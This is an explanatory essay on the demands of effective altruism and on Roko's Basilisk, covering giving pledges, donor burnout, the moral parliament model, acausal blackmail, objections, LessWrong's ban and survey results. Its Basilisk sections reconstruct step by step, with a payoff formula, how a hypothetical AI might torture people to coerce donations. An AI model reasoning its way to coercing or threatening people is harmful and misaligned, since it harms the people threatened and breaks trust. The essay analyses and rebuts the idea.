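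The philosopher John Arthur replied that people may give extra weight to their own interests simply because those interests are theirs. He also pointed out that the moderate principle would not require someone to give up fashionable clothes if they sincerely thought the clothes morally significant. In a later postscript, Singer granted that this made the moderate principle too weak, but he rejected Arthur's main claim as contrary to the impartiality that moral judgments involve. The pond example is hard to use to settle the disagreement, because a person who would ruin one suit to save one child has not obviously agreed to ruin a suit every day for life, and people's intuitions about the second case are much less firm.

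### The 10 per cent pledge

Toby Ord and William MacAskill took inspiration from Singer when they founded Giving What We Can, but asked members for only a tenth of their income. Berg (2024) finds that effective altruist organisations have generally settled on that figure, which is also prominent in the philosophical literature on the movement. Giving What We Can's *Why is the 10% Pledge 10%?* describes the figure as a balance between what is significant and what most people in wealthy countries can manage. It also mentions tithing, the Jewish and Christian tradition of giving a tenth, and calls 10 per cent a minimum that many members exceed.

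The arithmetic of saving lives does not single out 10 per cent as the right amount to give. A member who earns $50,000 and gives $5,000 could save another life by giving $4,000 more. The best consequentialist defence of the figure is that more people will agree to it than to a higher one. If members' incomes are similar, a group that asks for 50 per cent needs a fifth as many members to raise as much as a group that asks for 10 per cent. But asking for 50 per cent seems likely to put off far more than four fifths of the people who would pledge 10 per cent.

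Singer had discussed this kind of defence in 1972, when he considered the view that a moral code should not ask too much of ordinary people because they might then ignore all of it. He thought the risk was small, and that people's willingness to give depends greatly on what those around them give and expect. More importantly, he said the argument concerns only what to require of others. Most people's refusal to give 30 per cent would not excuse someone who could.

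Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025) reported that 10,000 people had taken the pledge, and that pledgers donated more than $50 million in 2024, or roughly $5,000 each. But the organisation does not know how many members keep their promise. According to its *Announcing our 2026 strategy*, it can directly see the giving of only about 30 per cent of them.

### Warm feelings and useful results

In spring 2009 Yudkowsky suggested a different way to make altruism easier. He distinguished "warm fuzzies", the glow of having helped someone, from "utilons", his name for units of actual good, and advised people to buy them separately. A new billionaire might secretly give $10,000 to a poor student about to drop out of college, for the glow, and another $100,000 to a fashionable prize fund, to impress friends. The rest of the charity budget should go wherever cold calculation showed that a dollar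 would do the most good. Yudkowsky thought this calculated part should be at least 20 times the part spent on fuzzies.

In his own, smaller example, he noticed a parked car with its boot open while on a walk, and knocked at the house to tell the owners. Because he worked for a charity, he wondered whether he could defend this as the best use of a minute. He decided that it was a "selfish good deed" that restored his willpower, and was surprised that it still did so when he thought of it that way.

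Utilitarians on the Felicifia forum were interested in the advice but unsure who needed it. Tomasik (2009), in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*, calculated that giving 95 per cent to risky projects with high expected value, and 5 per cent to help that the donor can see, is nearly as good as giving everything to the risky projects. Arepo, another member, objected that utilitarians don't care much about fuzzies and that other people wouldn't find the argument relevant. Tomasik replied that he might well follow the advice himself, because he found it hard to go through life knowing that his efforts had a more than 99.9 per cent chance of making no difference.

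This is sensible advice about dividing a budget, but it leaves open how large the budget should be, because Yudkowsky told the billionaire to donate however much he had already wanted to give. A person who feels guilty about keeping any money could follow the advice exactly and still feel guilty.

### Can giving make the donor happier?

In *Missed opportunities for doing well by doing good* (2010), a LessWrong user called multifoliaterose suggested that many people could lead happier, more fulfilling lives if they gave more to charity. Americans gave about 2.2 per cent of their disposable income, and he thought many of them could give considerably more. He recommended giving 5 or 10 per cent of a year's income as an experiment.

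His main evidence was his own experience. He was a graduate student on $20,000 a year who had felt vaguely guilty and mildly depressed for much of his life. In October 2009 a friend persuaded him to look at GiveWell's recommended charities, and he gave $1,000 to one of them, VillageReach. He gave another $500 in December without prompting. He wrote that the guilt and depression went away and that he was happier than he had been in eight years. He did not expect the next $1,500 to have the same effect.

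He also quoted Singer on a survey of 30,000 American households, in which people who gave to charity were 43 per cent more likely to call themselves very happy. Singer acknowledged that happy people may simply give more. In an experiment with 19 female students, donating to a food bank activated the brain's reward centres, but this brief response doesn't show that giving makes people's lives happier.

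Roko disagreed in the comments on *Missed opportunities for doing well by doing good*. He cited a study in which people's income rank within their age group or neighbourhood predicted happiness better than their absolute income, and concluded that giving away a significant share might make a donor less happy. He added that someone who wanted to feel good about giving could do so by donating half a per cent, preferably at a gala dinner with applause. A reader pointed out that the study ranked people by what they earned, and donating doesn't lower anyone's earnings.

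### The altruist's burden

Roko set out his view at length in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* on 22 July 2010, a day before he posted the Basilisk argument. He began by arguing that markets pay people for being useful to strangers and so turn them into "efficient little utilitarians". Charity has no such mechanism, because someone who saves a hundred people abroad gets nothing from them in return.

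He then borrowed an idea from public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies politics. A subsidy that gives a few firms millions and costs each taxpayer a few pence tends to survive, because the firms lobby for it and the taxpayers hardly notice. An efficient altruist does the reverse, giving less money and attention to a partner, children and friends in order to benefit billions of people slightly. Those close to the altruist have a reason to retaliate, and the beneficiaries ignore the donor. Even on Salamon's very generous figures, a $10,000 gift to reduce AI risk would lower each person's chance of dying by only about one in 90,000, and none of them would know who the donor was.

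Roko used "retaliation" mostly to mean ordinary social pressure, such as friends thinking the altruist is strange and potential partners keeping away. He said his relationships with his family had suffered. He also knew of an important figure in the field whose partner had pressed for less involvement, and he compared the feeling that only a small group understood the danger to being in a cult. He knew of nobody who had given away 99.5 per cent of their disposable income.

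Roko also cited some psychology experiments. Men primed to think about romance spent more on conspicuous luxuries, and became more helpful only where they could show heroism or dominance. Women became more helpful in public but not in private. He called this a small amount of evidence, which seems right, because the experiments measured what people do when they want to attract someone, not how anybody treats a partner who donates. The result for women even suggests that people expect others to admire visible generosity.

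Several readers thought Roko had blamed the wrong thing. One argued that people want attention from those close to them, and would resent an expensive hobby as much as service to society. Roko answered that this still supported his conclusion, since serving society as a whole was one more thing they would dislike.

Another reader suspected that the problem was unusual causes, and that a donor who supported tuberculosis treatment or VillageReach would have little trouble at home. Roko's personal examples do all come from work on existential risk. The objection also explains why some people in the movement found altruism so hard while others found it pleasant, since a friend who doesn't understand the cause sees only the sacrifice.

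A user called pjeby advised Roko to find other friends, such as GiveWell's staff. Someone quickly pointed out that friends are easier to replace than parents or a spouse. The advice may also have a drawback that nobody in the exchange mentioned, because a person whose friends all share one cause has more to lose by changing their mind about it.

People also argued about whether the largest sacrifices were necessary. One commenter thought Yudkowsky could have published his ideas online while holding an ordinary job, and compared the Singularity Institute to a "Relativity Foundation" that Einstein might have set up to support himself instead of working as a patent clerk. Yudkowsky replied that he could not do two jobs well, and that he found the suggestion insulting.

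The best reply to Roko was about how much to give. One reader wrote that a tenth of income is significant but won't make most givers noticeably poorer, and that a regular commitment may stop them wasting money. multifoliaterose said he had claimed only that most Americans would gain by giving somewhat more or choosing better charities, not that the donor's interests and everyone else's matched perfectly. Roko conceded that the two could match for small donations. He had already added a note to his post accepting that some middle point on the trade-off might be better than either extreme.

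With that concession, the two positions are largely compatible. Giving 5 per cent to a well-known charity may well be pleasant, even if giving nearly everything to a strange one would be miserable. Roko's remaining point was that people working on existential risk could not limit themselves to 5 per cent of their spare mental energy. This is a real difficulty that a pledge about money does not help with.

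A later visitor to the thread argued that people who believe they must give away almost everything they earn have little reason to earn more, much as workers have little reason to work hard under pure socialism. An ideal altruist would work just as hard anyway, but few people are like that, so asking people to give almost everything might raise less money than asking for a tenth.

### Shulman and the moral parliament

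Later that year Roko complained that a senior member of the institute had once criticised him for being unwilling, even in theory, to suffer torture for the cause. Carl Shulman recognised the conversation, telephoned Roko to check, and gave his own account on LessWrong. The two had been roommates in Oxford while Shulman was visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, and they had used extreme hypotheticals to work out what each valued.

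Shulman said he had meant almost the opposite of a demand for sacrifice. Neither he nor Roko was willing to make huge personal sacrifices for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. He had criticised Roko for talking as if saving the world were his main motive, and had told him to scale that back to match his actual motives. Looking back, Shulman thought he had been "a bit of a jerk" about it.

He held that radically self-sacrificing utilitarianism does not exist in humans and is a poor goal. People carried away by the good they might do try to put altruism far ahead of their relationships and their own comfort. Their other motives gradually return, leaving them exhausted or disillusioned, and they do less good than they would have with a more balanced life. Their visible suffering also puts off people who might have joined them.

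This is one participant's recollection, and he had an interest in defending the institute. But it fits how he described his own life. He gave his time and passed up a better-paid career in exchange for meaningful work and interesting company. He did not consider these large sacrifices, because he thought extra money does little for people in rich countries and skilled people can easily earn it. He had never heard anyone at the institute promise to make severe sacrifices.

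Shulman recommended Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model instead of self-sacrifice. In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), Bostrom asked what a person should do when they don't know which moral theory is correct. They can't just maximise expected value across the theories, because many theories deny that people should always do that, and it is hard to compare values even between those that agree. He suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

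Shulman quoted Bostrom's example of someone who gives 10 per cent probability to total utilitarianism and 90 per cent to egoism, the view that people should pursue their own good. A parliament of 100 delegates would have 10 utilitarians and 90 egoists. Under simple majority voting, the egoists would win every time and have no reason to offer the utilitarians anything. A later Oxford working paper, *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, instead recommends proportional chances voting, in which an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of winning.

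Suppose this person earns $50,000. The utilitarians want to give away $40,000 and the egoists want to give nothing. If they simply vote, there is a one-in-ten chance that $40,000 goes to bednets, which saves one life on average. If each doubling of spending money is worth the same to the egoists, a common assumption in economics, they would find that chance as bad as losing about $7,400 for certain.

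| Decision | Lives saved on average | Loss to the egoists, as a certain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without a deal | 1 | $7,400 |
| Agree to give $4,000 | 1 | $4,000 |
| Agree to give $5,000 | 1.25 | $5,000 |
| Agree to give $7,400 | 1.85 | $7,400 |

Both groups do better with any agreed gift between $4,000 and $7,400, or about 8 to 15 per cent of income. The person would give that much and otherwise live selfishly, which is close to the outcome Bostrom described. The range includes 10 per cent partly by luck, since the range depends on what the utilitarians ask for and how the egoists value money.

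Weighting each moral theory by its probability, without a parliament, gives a very different answer. If a stranger's life gets a weight of 0.1 and the donor's own comfort a weight of 0.9, the donor should keep giving $4,000 at a time until that sum is worth more to them than a ninth of a life. Most people would have to give up nearly all their comforts before reaching that point. The parliament prevents a theory with a small share of belief from dominating the decision just because it involves large numbers. Utilitarians can still win the issues that matter most to them by giving way on others.

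The model has clear weaknesses. Bostrom's early sketch left the rules so vague that critics could not tell what such a parliament would decide. His example also treats selfishness as a moral theory with a 90 per cent chance of being true, when many people who spend money on themselves consider their selfishness a weakness. Singer would presumably give egoism very few seats. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism gets almost no relief from its demands. Shulman also used the model to balance motives, and it seems more useful for that, because a person can have selfish desires without believing they are justified.

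### Evidence of harm

Shulman's warning about burnout is plausible, but the evidence on how often moral demands harm people is poor. Of the 303 respondents to the 2018 EA mental health survey, 45 per cent reported a formal diagnosis of at least one mental health condition, and 71 per cent reported a diagnosed or suspected condition. In the countries used for comparison, no more than about 25 per cent of people had a mental disorder. Over two weeks, the respondents worked 16,737 hours and lost 1,758 hours of work to mental health problems.

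These figures don't show that effective altruism makes people ill. People who have had mental health problems are more likely to answer a survey about them, and the movement may attract such people. The survey also counted diagnoses from years ago, which national figures might leave out.

Respondents who were more involved in the movement tended to have slightly better mental health, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that deeper involvement causes mental illness, partly because people who burned out and left would be unlikely to take part.

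The 2021 survey had 352 responses and is even less useful for estimating how common the problems are, because the organisers invited people who were already struggling. Of the 322 who said what they could use support with, 66 per cent chose anxiety, 60 per cent depression and 49 per cent burnout. Six respondents wrote that they had trouble finding therapists who accepted their values or whom they could trust. Some therapists had apparently treated the wish to do the most good possible as a symptom, or worried that the client would get lost in helping others.

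Neither survey measured how much people had given up or whether they felt obliged to give more, so the results can't separate the effects of a demanding morality from those of overwork, insecure jobs or fear of AI. Comparing people before and after they joined would be far more informative. One person quoted in the 2018 analysis thought that anxious people find something to feel guilty about anyway, and that without utilitarian guilt they would have feminist guilt or guilt about kindness. That may be true of some people, but believing that the money spent on every coffee could have saved lives gives them unusually strong grounds for guilt.

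Effective altruist organisations have since become more careful about this. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits Singer's essay with inspiring the organisation's founders, but warns that taking the drowning child analogy too literally can lead to guilt and eventually to inaction. It recommends manageable action and "healthy boundaries". *The 10% Pledge*, also from Giving What We Can, offers a trial pledge to people who aren't ready to give a tenth of their income. They can choose any percentage and how long to give it.

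## The Basilisk argument and the ban on discussing it

On 23 July 2010, the day after he complained about how altruism had hurt him socially, Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", a proposal for people who thought they ought to give everything to reduce existential risk but could not bring themselves to do it. In it, he suggested that a benevolent AI might one day punish such people, and took this as a reason to change the design of the AI that the Singularity Institute hoped to build. Most later accounts describe only the suggested punishment.

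### A way out for donors

The proposal relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended in the Sequences. On this view, everything that could happen does happen in some branch of reality, so a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in at least one branch. Roko suggested buying a ticket and firmly committing to donate all the winnings to AI research. Some version of the donor would then give a fortune, and the other versions could carry on as before. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure", according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site that has often criticised LessWrong.

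Even if the physics is right, buying the ticket raises less for AI research than donating the money directly. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and has one chance in 100 million of winning $50 million. Averaged over the branches, it raises 50 cents, half of what donating the dollar would. It is also hard to see why an AI that wanted people to give more would accept a ticket instead of a donation.

### What Roko feared from CEV

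Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for the goal of a Friendly AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and act on that instead of a list of values from its programmers. For example, if someone reached for a glass of petrol thinking it was water, CEV was meant to respect the wish they would have if they knew what was in the glass. Yudkowsky called the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had written it, but people at LessWrong still discussed it as a plan in 2010.

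Under CEV, the AI's designers deliberately leave open what it will do, because they might be wrong about ethics. Roko thought the AI might do something terrible. He wrote that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but gave less than 100 per cent of their disposable income to reducing them. Precommitting means binding oneself in advance to an action one might later prefer to avoid. The threat would make people give more, which would raise the chance that the AI came into existence and that things went well.

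Roko guessed that the victims might be the less generous half of the people who were trying to reduce existential risk, while everyone who had ignored the problem enjoyed a world of plenty. Someone who gave 10 per cent of their income to the cause would fall far short of the standard. He admitted that this was unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". He also thought that people who had considered the possibility of punishment were more likely to be targeted, since the threat could work only on them.

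Such a threat gives people a strong reason never to learn about existential risk, even though the policy behind it is meant to reduce that risk.

### Timeless decision theory and blackmail

The AI would be threatening people who lived before it existed, and an ordinary threat can't work backwards in time. To explain how this one might, Roko used ideas that Yudkowsky and others had developed for a different purpose.

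In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. The account on the Alignment Forum, which began as a LessWrong wiki page, gives these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10 | $0 |
| You defect | $15 | $1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, which tells people to choose the act that causes the best results, recommends defecting. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, the copy will do whatever you do. You will each get $10 if you cooperate, but only $1 if you follow causal decision theory and defect.

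Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A being that predicts people very well offers you two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The money is already in place, so a causal reasoner takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. People who take only the second box usually get $1 million. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking one box has the higher average payoff when q × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, that is, when q is above 50.05 per cent.

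Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as though it were determining the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in a copy of the agent or an accurate prediction of it. Such an agent cooperates with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma and leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. The theory was unfinished, and Yudkowsky's paper on it, about 120 pages long, leaves the formal version for later. The cryptographer Wei Dai developed a related theory, updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy instead of the best single act.

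Acausal reasoning means choosing based on what another agent would predict or compute about you, with no causal contact between the two of you. It allows cooperation across any distance, and apparently also blackmail. The Alignment Forum illustrates the blackmail with Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a program that will run only later. Bob will do things Alice would hate unless she leaves him a large sum of money. If Alice has read Bob's code and is sure that someone will run it, she has a reason to pay, even though Bob does not exist yet. But if Bob reasons causally, she can safely keep her money, because she can see from the code that he will not waste effort punishing her after she has made her choice.

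Roko did not invent the idea of acausal blackmail. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had written about it on LessWrong in March 2010, after Yudkowsky described his theory at a workshop. Carl Shulman later said that Roko's post used garbled versions of some work he and Roko had discussed.

### The argument step by step

Roko's post was dense, and he developed his argument further in the comments. It can be rebuilt as follows, with the kind of premise in brackets:

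1. People may one day build a superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's CEV. (A forecast)
2. Such an AI would place enormous value on having arrived sooner and more safely. About 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them. (Utilitarian)
3. It would be willing to make some people suffer if this prevented much more suffering or death. (Utilitarian)
4. People alive today can predict what it would do, and the prediction can influence them as a present threat would. (Decision-theoretic)
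5. It would carry out the punishment even after their choices were past, because otherwise they would have predicted a bluff. (Decision-theoretic)
6. If they had died by then, it could simulate them, and a simulation of you is you. (Personal identity)
7. So people who know about existential risk, and especially those who have thought about this punishment, should expect to suffer unless they give everything they can.

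RationalWiki stresses the daily deaths in step 2, but Roko's central passage is about raising the chance of a good future. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument that safety matters far more than speed will find Roko's reason much stronger.

The utilitarian steps produce the threat only when combined with acausal reasoning. A perfectly utilitarian AI that reasoned causally would see no benefit in hurting people for choices they had already made. The utilitarian steps are also not strictly necessary, since a selfish AI that reasoned acausally might threaten people in order to exist. Utilitarianism adds the idea that an AI with good values might do this. Someone who believes in rights would deny that the AI may torture a person merely to influence others, even if doing so increased total welfare. Most people who justify deterrence also think it should target only those who have done something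 wrong, whereas Roko's targets had helped a good cause and kept some of their money.

RationalWiki's article slightly overstates the importance of step 6 when it describes the whole argument as meaningless without it, on the grounds that nobody who thinks of the simulation as a different person would fear for themselves. People who were still alive when the AI arrived could suffer in person, and many on LessWrong expected to be. Step 6 matters for those who die first, but reconstructing a particular dead person would take a vast amount of information, most of which would no longer exist. Even someone who doesn't regard an accurate copy as themselves might dread its suffering if they care about others.

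### An illustration of when a threat pays

Suppose that carrying out a punishment costs c, that the threat raises the chance of a good outcome by p, and that the good outcome has value V. The punishment is worthwhile only if

p × V > c

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. Let V be 7 billion lives, roughly the number of people alive in 2010. Suppose the AI punishes 100 people and each punishment is as bad as ten deaths, so c is 1,000 lives.

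| How people respond to the threat | p | p × V, in lives | Does punishing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They predict it and give more | 1 in a million | 7,000 | Yes |
| They ignore threats | 0 | 0 | No |
| They turn against the AI and hinder it | −1 in a million | −7,000 | No |

If people ignore threats, p is zero, and the punishment isn't worthwhile however large V is. But this holds only if p is exactly zero or small enough relative to V. If V includes 10^45 future people, a 1 in 10^36 chance of success is worth a billion lives, and punishing is worthwhile again. Pascal's mugging has the same form, except that here it is the AI whose calculation depends on tiny probabilities.

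The last row may be the most realistic. In the comments on the original post, a user called Gerard predicted that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates rather than more donations. Roko answered that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and that CEV should be replaced with a design that could not use such incentives on people who reduce existential risk. A threat that provokes this response makes the AI less likely to exist, and a larger V then makes the threat a worse idea.

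### Objections to the argument

In 2014 Yudkowsky explained on Reddit why he thought the Basilisk would not work. The most obvious obstacle, he wrote, is that an AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat. By the time it can punish anyone, people have either donated or not, and torture would only use up resources. Many readers had dismissed Roko's argument for this reason.

This objection is decisive under causal decision theory, but someone who accepts acausal reasoning can't rely on it. The same objection applies to cooperating with a copy of yourself, since your choice doesn't cause the copy's choice either. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and noted that most theories that permit cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also cast doubt on the simple reply to the Basilisk.

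Another of his objections does hold up. The threat works only if people know a great deal about the AI. The best outcome for the AI is that people believe in the punishment and it never has to carry it out, so people would need to be able to tell a real threat from a bluff. To do that, they would have to understand the AI's reasoning in detail, as Alice understands Bob's code. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. RationalWiki compares the task to an ant modelling a human being.

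How much knowledge the threat requires is debatable. According to a discussion of *acausal normalcy* on the EA Forum, two agents need not simulate each other, because each could write a proof about how the other will behave, which takes far less computing. This makes acausal dealings between two AIs more plausible, if each can inspect the other. It does little to help a donor in 2010, who had no code to inspect or base a proof on, because the AI did not exist and nobody knew how to build it.

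The reply that fits best with acausal reasoning is to refuse blackmail as a policy. Yudkowsky gave it on the day of the post, when he told readers to accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". An AI that can predict people accurately enough to threaten them can also predict that they won't give in. If it can't predict that, its model of them is probably too inaccurate for the threat to work, and perhaps too inaccurate to count as a simulation of them.

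He later gave an example of such a policy in a different context. Suppose two people can split $10 if they agree, and get nothing if they don't. You think $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6 and claims to be committed to it. You could agree with a probability slightly below five in six. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so demanding $6 would be no better than asking for a fair share, and announcing the commitment earlier wouldn't help.

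The policy has weaknesses. Nobody has proved that a good decision theory would always refuse blackmail, or found a fully satisfactory way to tell a threat from an offer. An AI that promised donors paradise and left everyone else alone would be making an offer, yet the difference in outcome between donating and not donating might be just as large as under a threat. The natural test is whether the AI would treat people badly even if it could not influence them, but this requires knowing what it would otherwise do. People also struggle to stick to policies when they are frightened. Still, a person can decline to act on the argument, and RationalWiki reminds worried readers that no decision theory is binding on them.

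Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that torture and blackmail are contrary to what humans want, so he put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it at about zero. This objection doesn't depend on any decision theory, so it also survives. But it can't settle the matter alone, because Roko's point was that CEV might turn out to endorse the punishment. People have believed in divine punishment for thousands of years, and most societies still use punishment as a deterrent. Yudkowsky's confidence seems reasonable, but it depends on what humanity would want after long reflection, which nobody has worked out.

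He added that if he ever expected such a result from some design, he would build a different AI. Roko had recommended the same thing, but the two men disagreed about whether CEV would torture donors.

Other readers treated the argument as a new form of Pascal's wager. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, by the anthropologist Beth Singler, develops the comparison and discusses such thought experiments as implicit religion, meaning commitments that are religious in form but not part of an official faith. The "many gods" reply to Pascal, that some other god might want the opposite, applies here too. Yudkowsky said in the original discussion that one could just as easily imagine an AI opposed to Roko's, and in 2020 Roko accepted that the argument failed for this reason. As with the mugger, the reply works only if the opposing threats cancel out exactly. It is more convincing when combined with the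 point about knowledge, because a person who can't model any of these AIs has little reason to think one is more likely than its opposite.

The argument also needs many things to be true at once. If there are nine independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 1 in 512. A few months after the post, Roko wrote that the probability he had in mind was something like 1 in 500. That seems much too high, because several of the conditions look far less likely than 50%. Still, his estimate was far above the one-in-a-trillion odds of a Pascal's mugging, and it put the danger to him above many risks that people insure against.

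### The deletion and the ban

Roko mentioned in the post that somebody at the Singularity Institute had worried about this kind of punishment so much that they had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky replied angrily, calling Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters. He said that superintelligences could only have a motive to carry out blackmail if people thought in enough detail about them doing so. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about this would know the necessary details, and wasn't sure he knew them himself.

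Within four hours he had deleted the post and its comments. He wrote in a notice that the original version had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify the deletion even if, as he hoped, everything in the post was false. He banned further discussion of the topic.

Roko left the site and deleted his other posts and comments. When he returned briefly some months later, he wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas" and had never come across the link that first led him to them.

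In 2014 Yudkowsky said that people had misread his anger. He had thought Roko was obviously wrong about CEV. But he was shocked that Roko, who believed he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture anyone who thought of it, had immediately put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky also feared that someone might repair the argument, and he saw no reason to leave it up, since reading it could not benefit anyone. Philosophers use the term "information hazard" for information that can cause harm merely by spreading, and he thought that not publishing such information was common decency.

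This account mostly fits the comment he wrote at the time. He did not endorse the idea that a Friendly AI would torture donors, but he did write that Roko's post potentially gave superintelligences a greater motive "to do extremely evil things", so outsiders reasonably concluded that he took some version of the danger seriously. He was cautious because he thought a small chance of a terrible harm outweighed the loss of a useless post, which was ordinary expected-value reasoning but left out the effect of the ban itself.

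Deleting the post made the argument famous. Readers who had missed it wanted to know what could be so dangerous, and people passed copies around. A LessWrong user noticed the resemblance to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which an image called the Basilisk kills people who look at it. Another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. Shulman wrote in late 2010 that Yudkowsky had meant well but that the deletion was clearly a mistake, because it had led more people to read the idea. He thought later deletions were fairly futile. Yudkowsky eventually called the removal "a huge mistake".

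The ban also hurt some of the people it was supposed to protect. The deleted comments contained many arguments against the Basilisk, and moderators later removed more of these arguments. Worried readers could find hints that the idea was dangerous but had trouble finding anyone who would explain why it was not. Some wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help, and the editors responded with an article on the Basilisk.

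One user protested the ban with a threat that closely resembled the one in the banned argument. The user threatened to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely every time a moderator deleted a post, by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting a harmful regulation passed. Readers took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky did not give in, following the policy he had recommended to people worried about threats from AI.

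Two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky started a thread on Reddit where people could discuss the Basilisk freely. LessWrong lifted its ban in October 2015, a little over five years after imposing it.

### RationalWiki's account and LessWrong's

While the ban lasted, most outsiders learned about the affair from RationalWiki. An early passage on the site mocked LessWrong for suppressing a horrible idea and said that LessWrong's users "really do believe that". In July 2014 the magazine Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which claimed that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the premises the argument requires.

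Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, answered these accounts in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). One of his two main complaints was that other users had promptly rejected Roko's argument, so its appearance on an open forum was little evidence of what the community believed. The other was that critics had reversed the argument's purpose. RationalWiki had introduced it as a reason to support certain ideas about AI or even donate money, but gave no example of anyone using it to raise funds. Roko had argued that nobody should build such an AI because it would torture people.

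Bensinger is right about Roko's conclusion, and the later version of RationalWiki's article accepts that one of Roko's aims was to show a flaw in CEV. Roko's scenario does also give a frightened donor a reason to give money. Roko wrote that readers could respond by giving more, though he warned that thinking this way would make them more likely targets. Accusing the institute of using the threat to raise money would require evidence that somebody there had done so, and an institute trying to profit from the argument would be unlikely to have deleted it.

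Both sides had some evidence about whether people believed the argument. RationalWiki's article describes the deleted comments as full of refutations, which supports Bensinger. But it also reports that some commenters complained that reading the post had put them in greater danger. It adds that Michael Anissimov, who had once run advocacy for the institute, said in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously. Most likely, a few people believed it, more were uneasy because Yudkowsky had reacted so strongly, and most thought it was wrong.

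Bensinger blamed much of the confusion on LessWrong's moderation, which had kept members from explaining what they thought. A user made the same point more bluntly in *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about a 2014 web comic that mentioned the Basilisk. The user wrote that RationalWiki might have misrepresented the idea, but Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people learned about it there after he had spent years censoring discussion of it on LessWrong.

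### How many people worried

The LessWrong Diaspora Survey of 2016 gives the best figures on what readers thought. It had 3,083 respondents, though only about half answered most of the questions about the Basilisk. Of the 2,077 who said whether they knew the thought experiment, 73 per cent did, and another 8 per cent had heard of it without knowing what it was. Nearly as many had learned about it from RationalWiki (20 per cent) as from Roko's own post.

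| Question | Answer | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | Yes | 5.1% |
| | Yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 23.1% |
| | No | 71.8% |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about it? | Yes | 8.8% |
| | Yes, but only because I worry about everything | 11.8% |
| | No | 79.4% |
| Are you worrying about it now? | Yes | 1.8% |
| | Yes, but only because I worry about everything | 3.7% |
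| | No | 94.5% |

Seventy-five people (5.1 per cent) called the argument correct. Eight of them had also said they didn't know what the Basilisk was, and some others may have been joking.

Most of the worry was brief. When asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 47 per cent of respondents said none, and about 6 per cent said a day or longer, including 13 people (under 1 per cent) who said a month or longer. The answers are not entirely consistent, since 804 people reported at least a few seconds of worry but only 331 said they had ever felt anxious. Respondents evidently disagreed about what counts as worry or anxiety. Those with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely to have felt anxious about the Basilisk. Autism made less difference, although Auerbach had quoted a friend as saying that belief in the Basilisk might be a "referendum on autism".

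Respondents also said whether they considered such thought experiments dangerous. Seventeen per cent chose the danger of making everybody involved look foolish, while 13 per cent chose any danger from decision theory, with or without social dangers.

The survey found little sign that fear of the Basilisk had made people give large sums. Those who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to donate to MIRI, but so were those who had only worried about it, and people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to worry about the Basilisk and to donate to MIRI. Those who thought the argument correct had given $6,601 in all, about 5 per cent of the total, which is roughly their share of the respondents. The most common donation among people who had worried was $10, presumably less than they would have given if they had expected to be tortured for giving less than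 everything.

These figures describe people who chose to take a survey six years after the post. People whom the idea had driven away from the community probably did not take it, and nobody ran a similar survey in 2010. The figures are consistent with a large majority rejecting the argument and a small number suffering real distress.

### The Zizians

Ziz LaSota, who became notorious for other reasons, later came to believe in a threat related to the Basilisk. According to *Net Negative*, a post on her blog, she started reading about effective altruism and existential risk in 2012, and began donating to MIRI. She later broke with the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area and attracted a small group of followers, whom outsiders call the Zizians. The New York Times reported in 2025 that she had been preoccupied with the Basilisk. On her blog she described coming to believe that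 if she kept trying to save the world, unfriendly AIs would torture her "until the end of the universe".

This nearly reverses Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little. It also illustrates the "many gods" problem, because someone who takes both threats seriously can expect torture whether they help or not.

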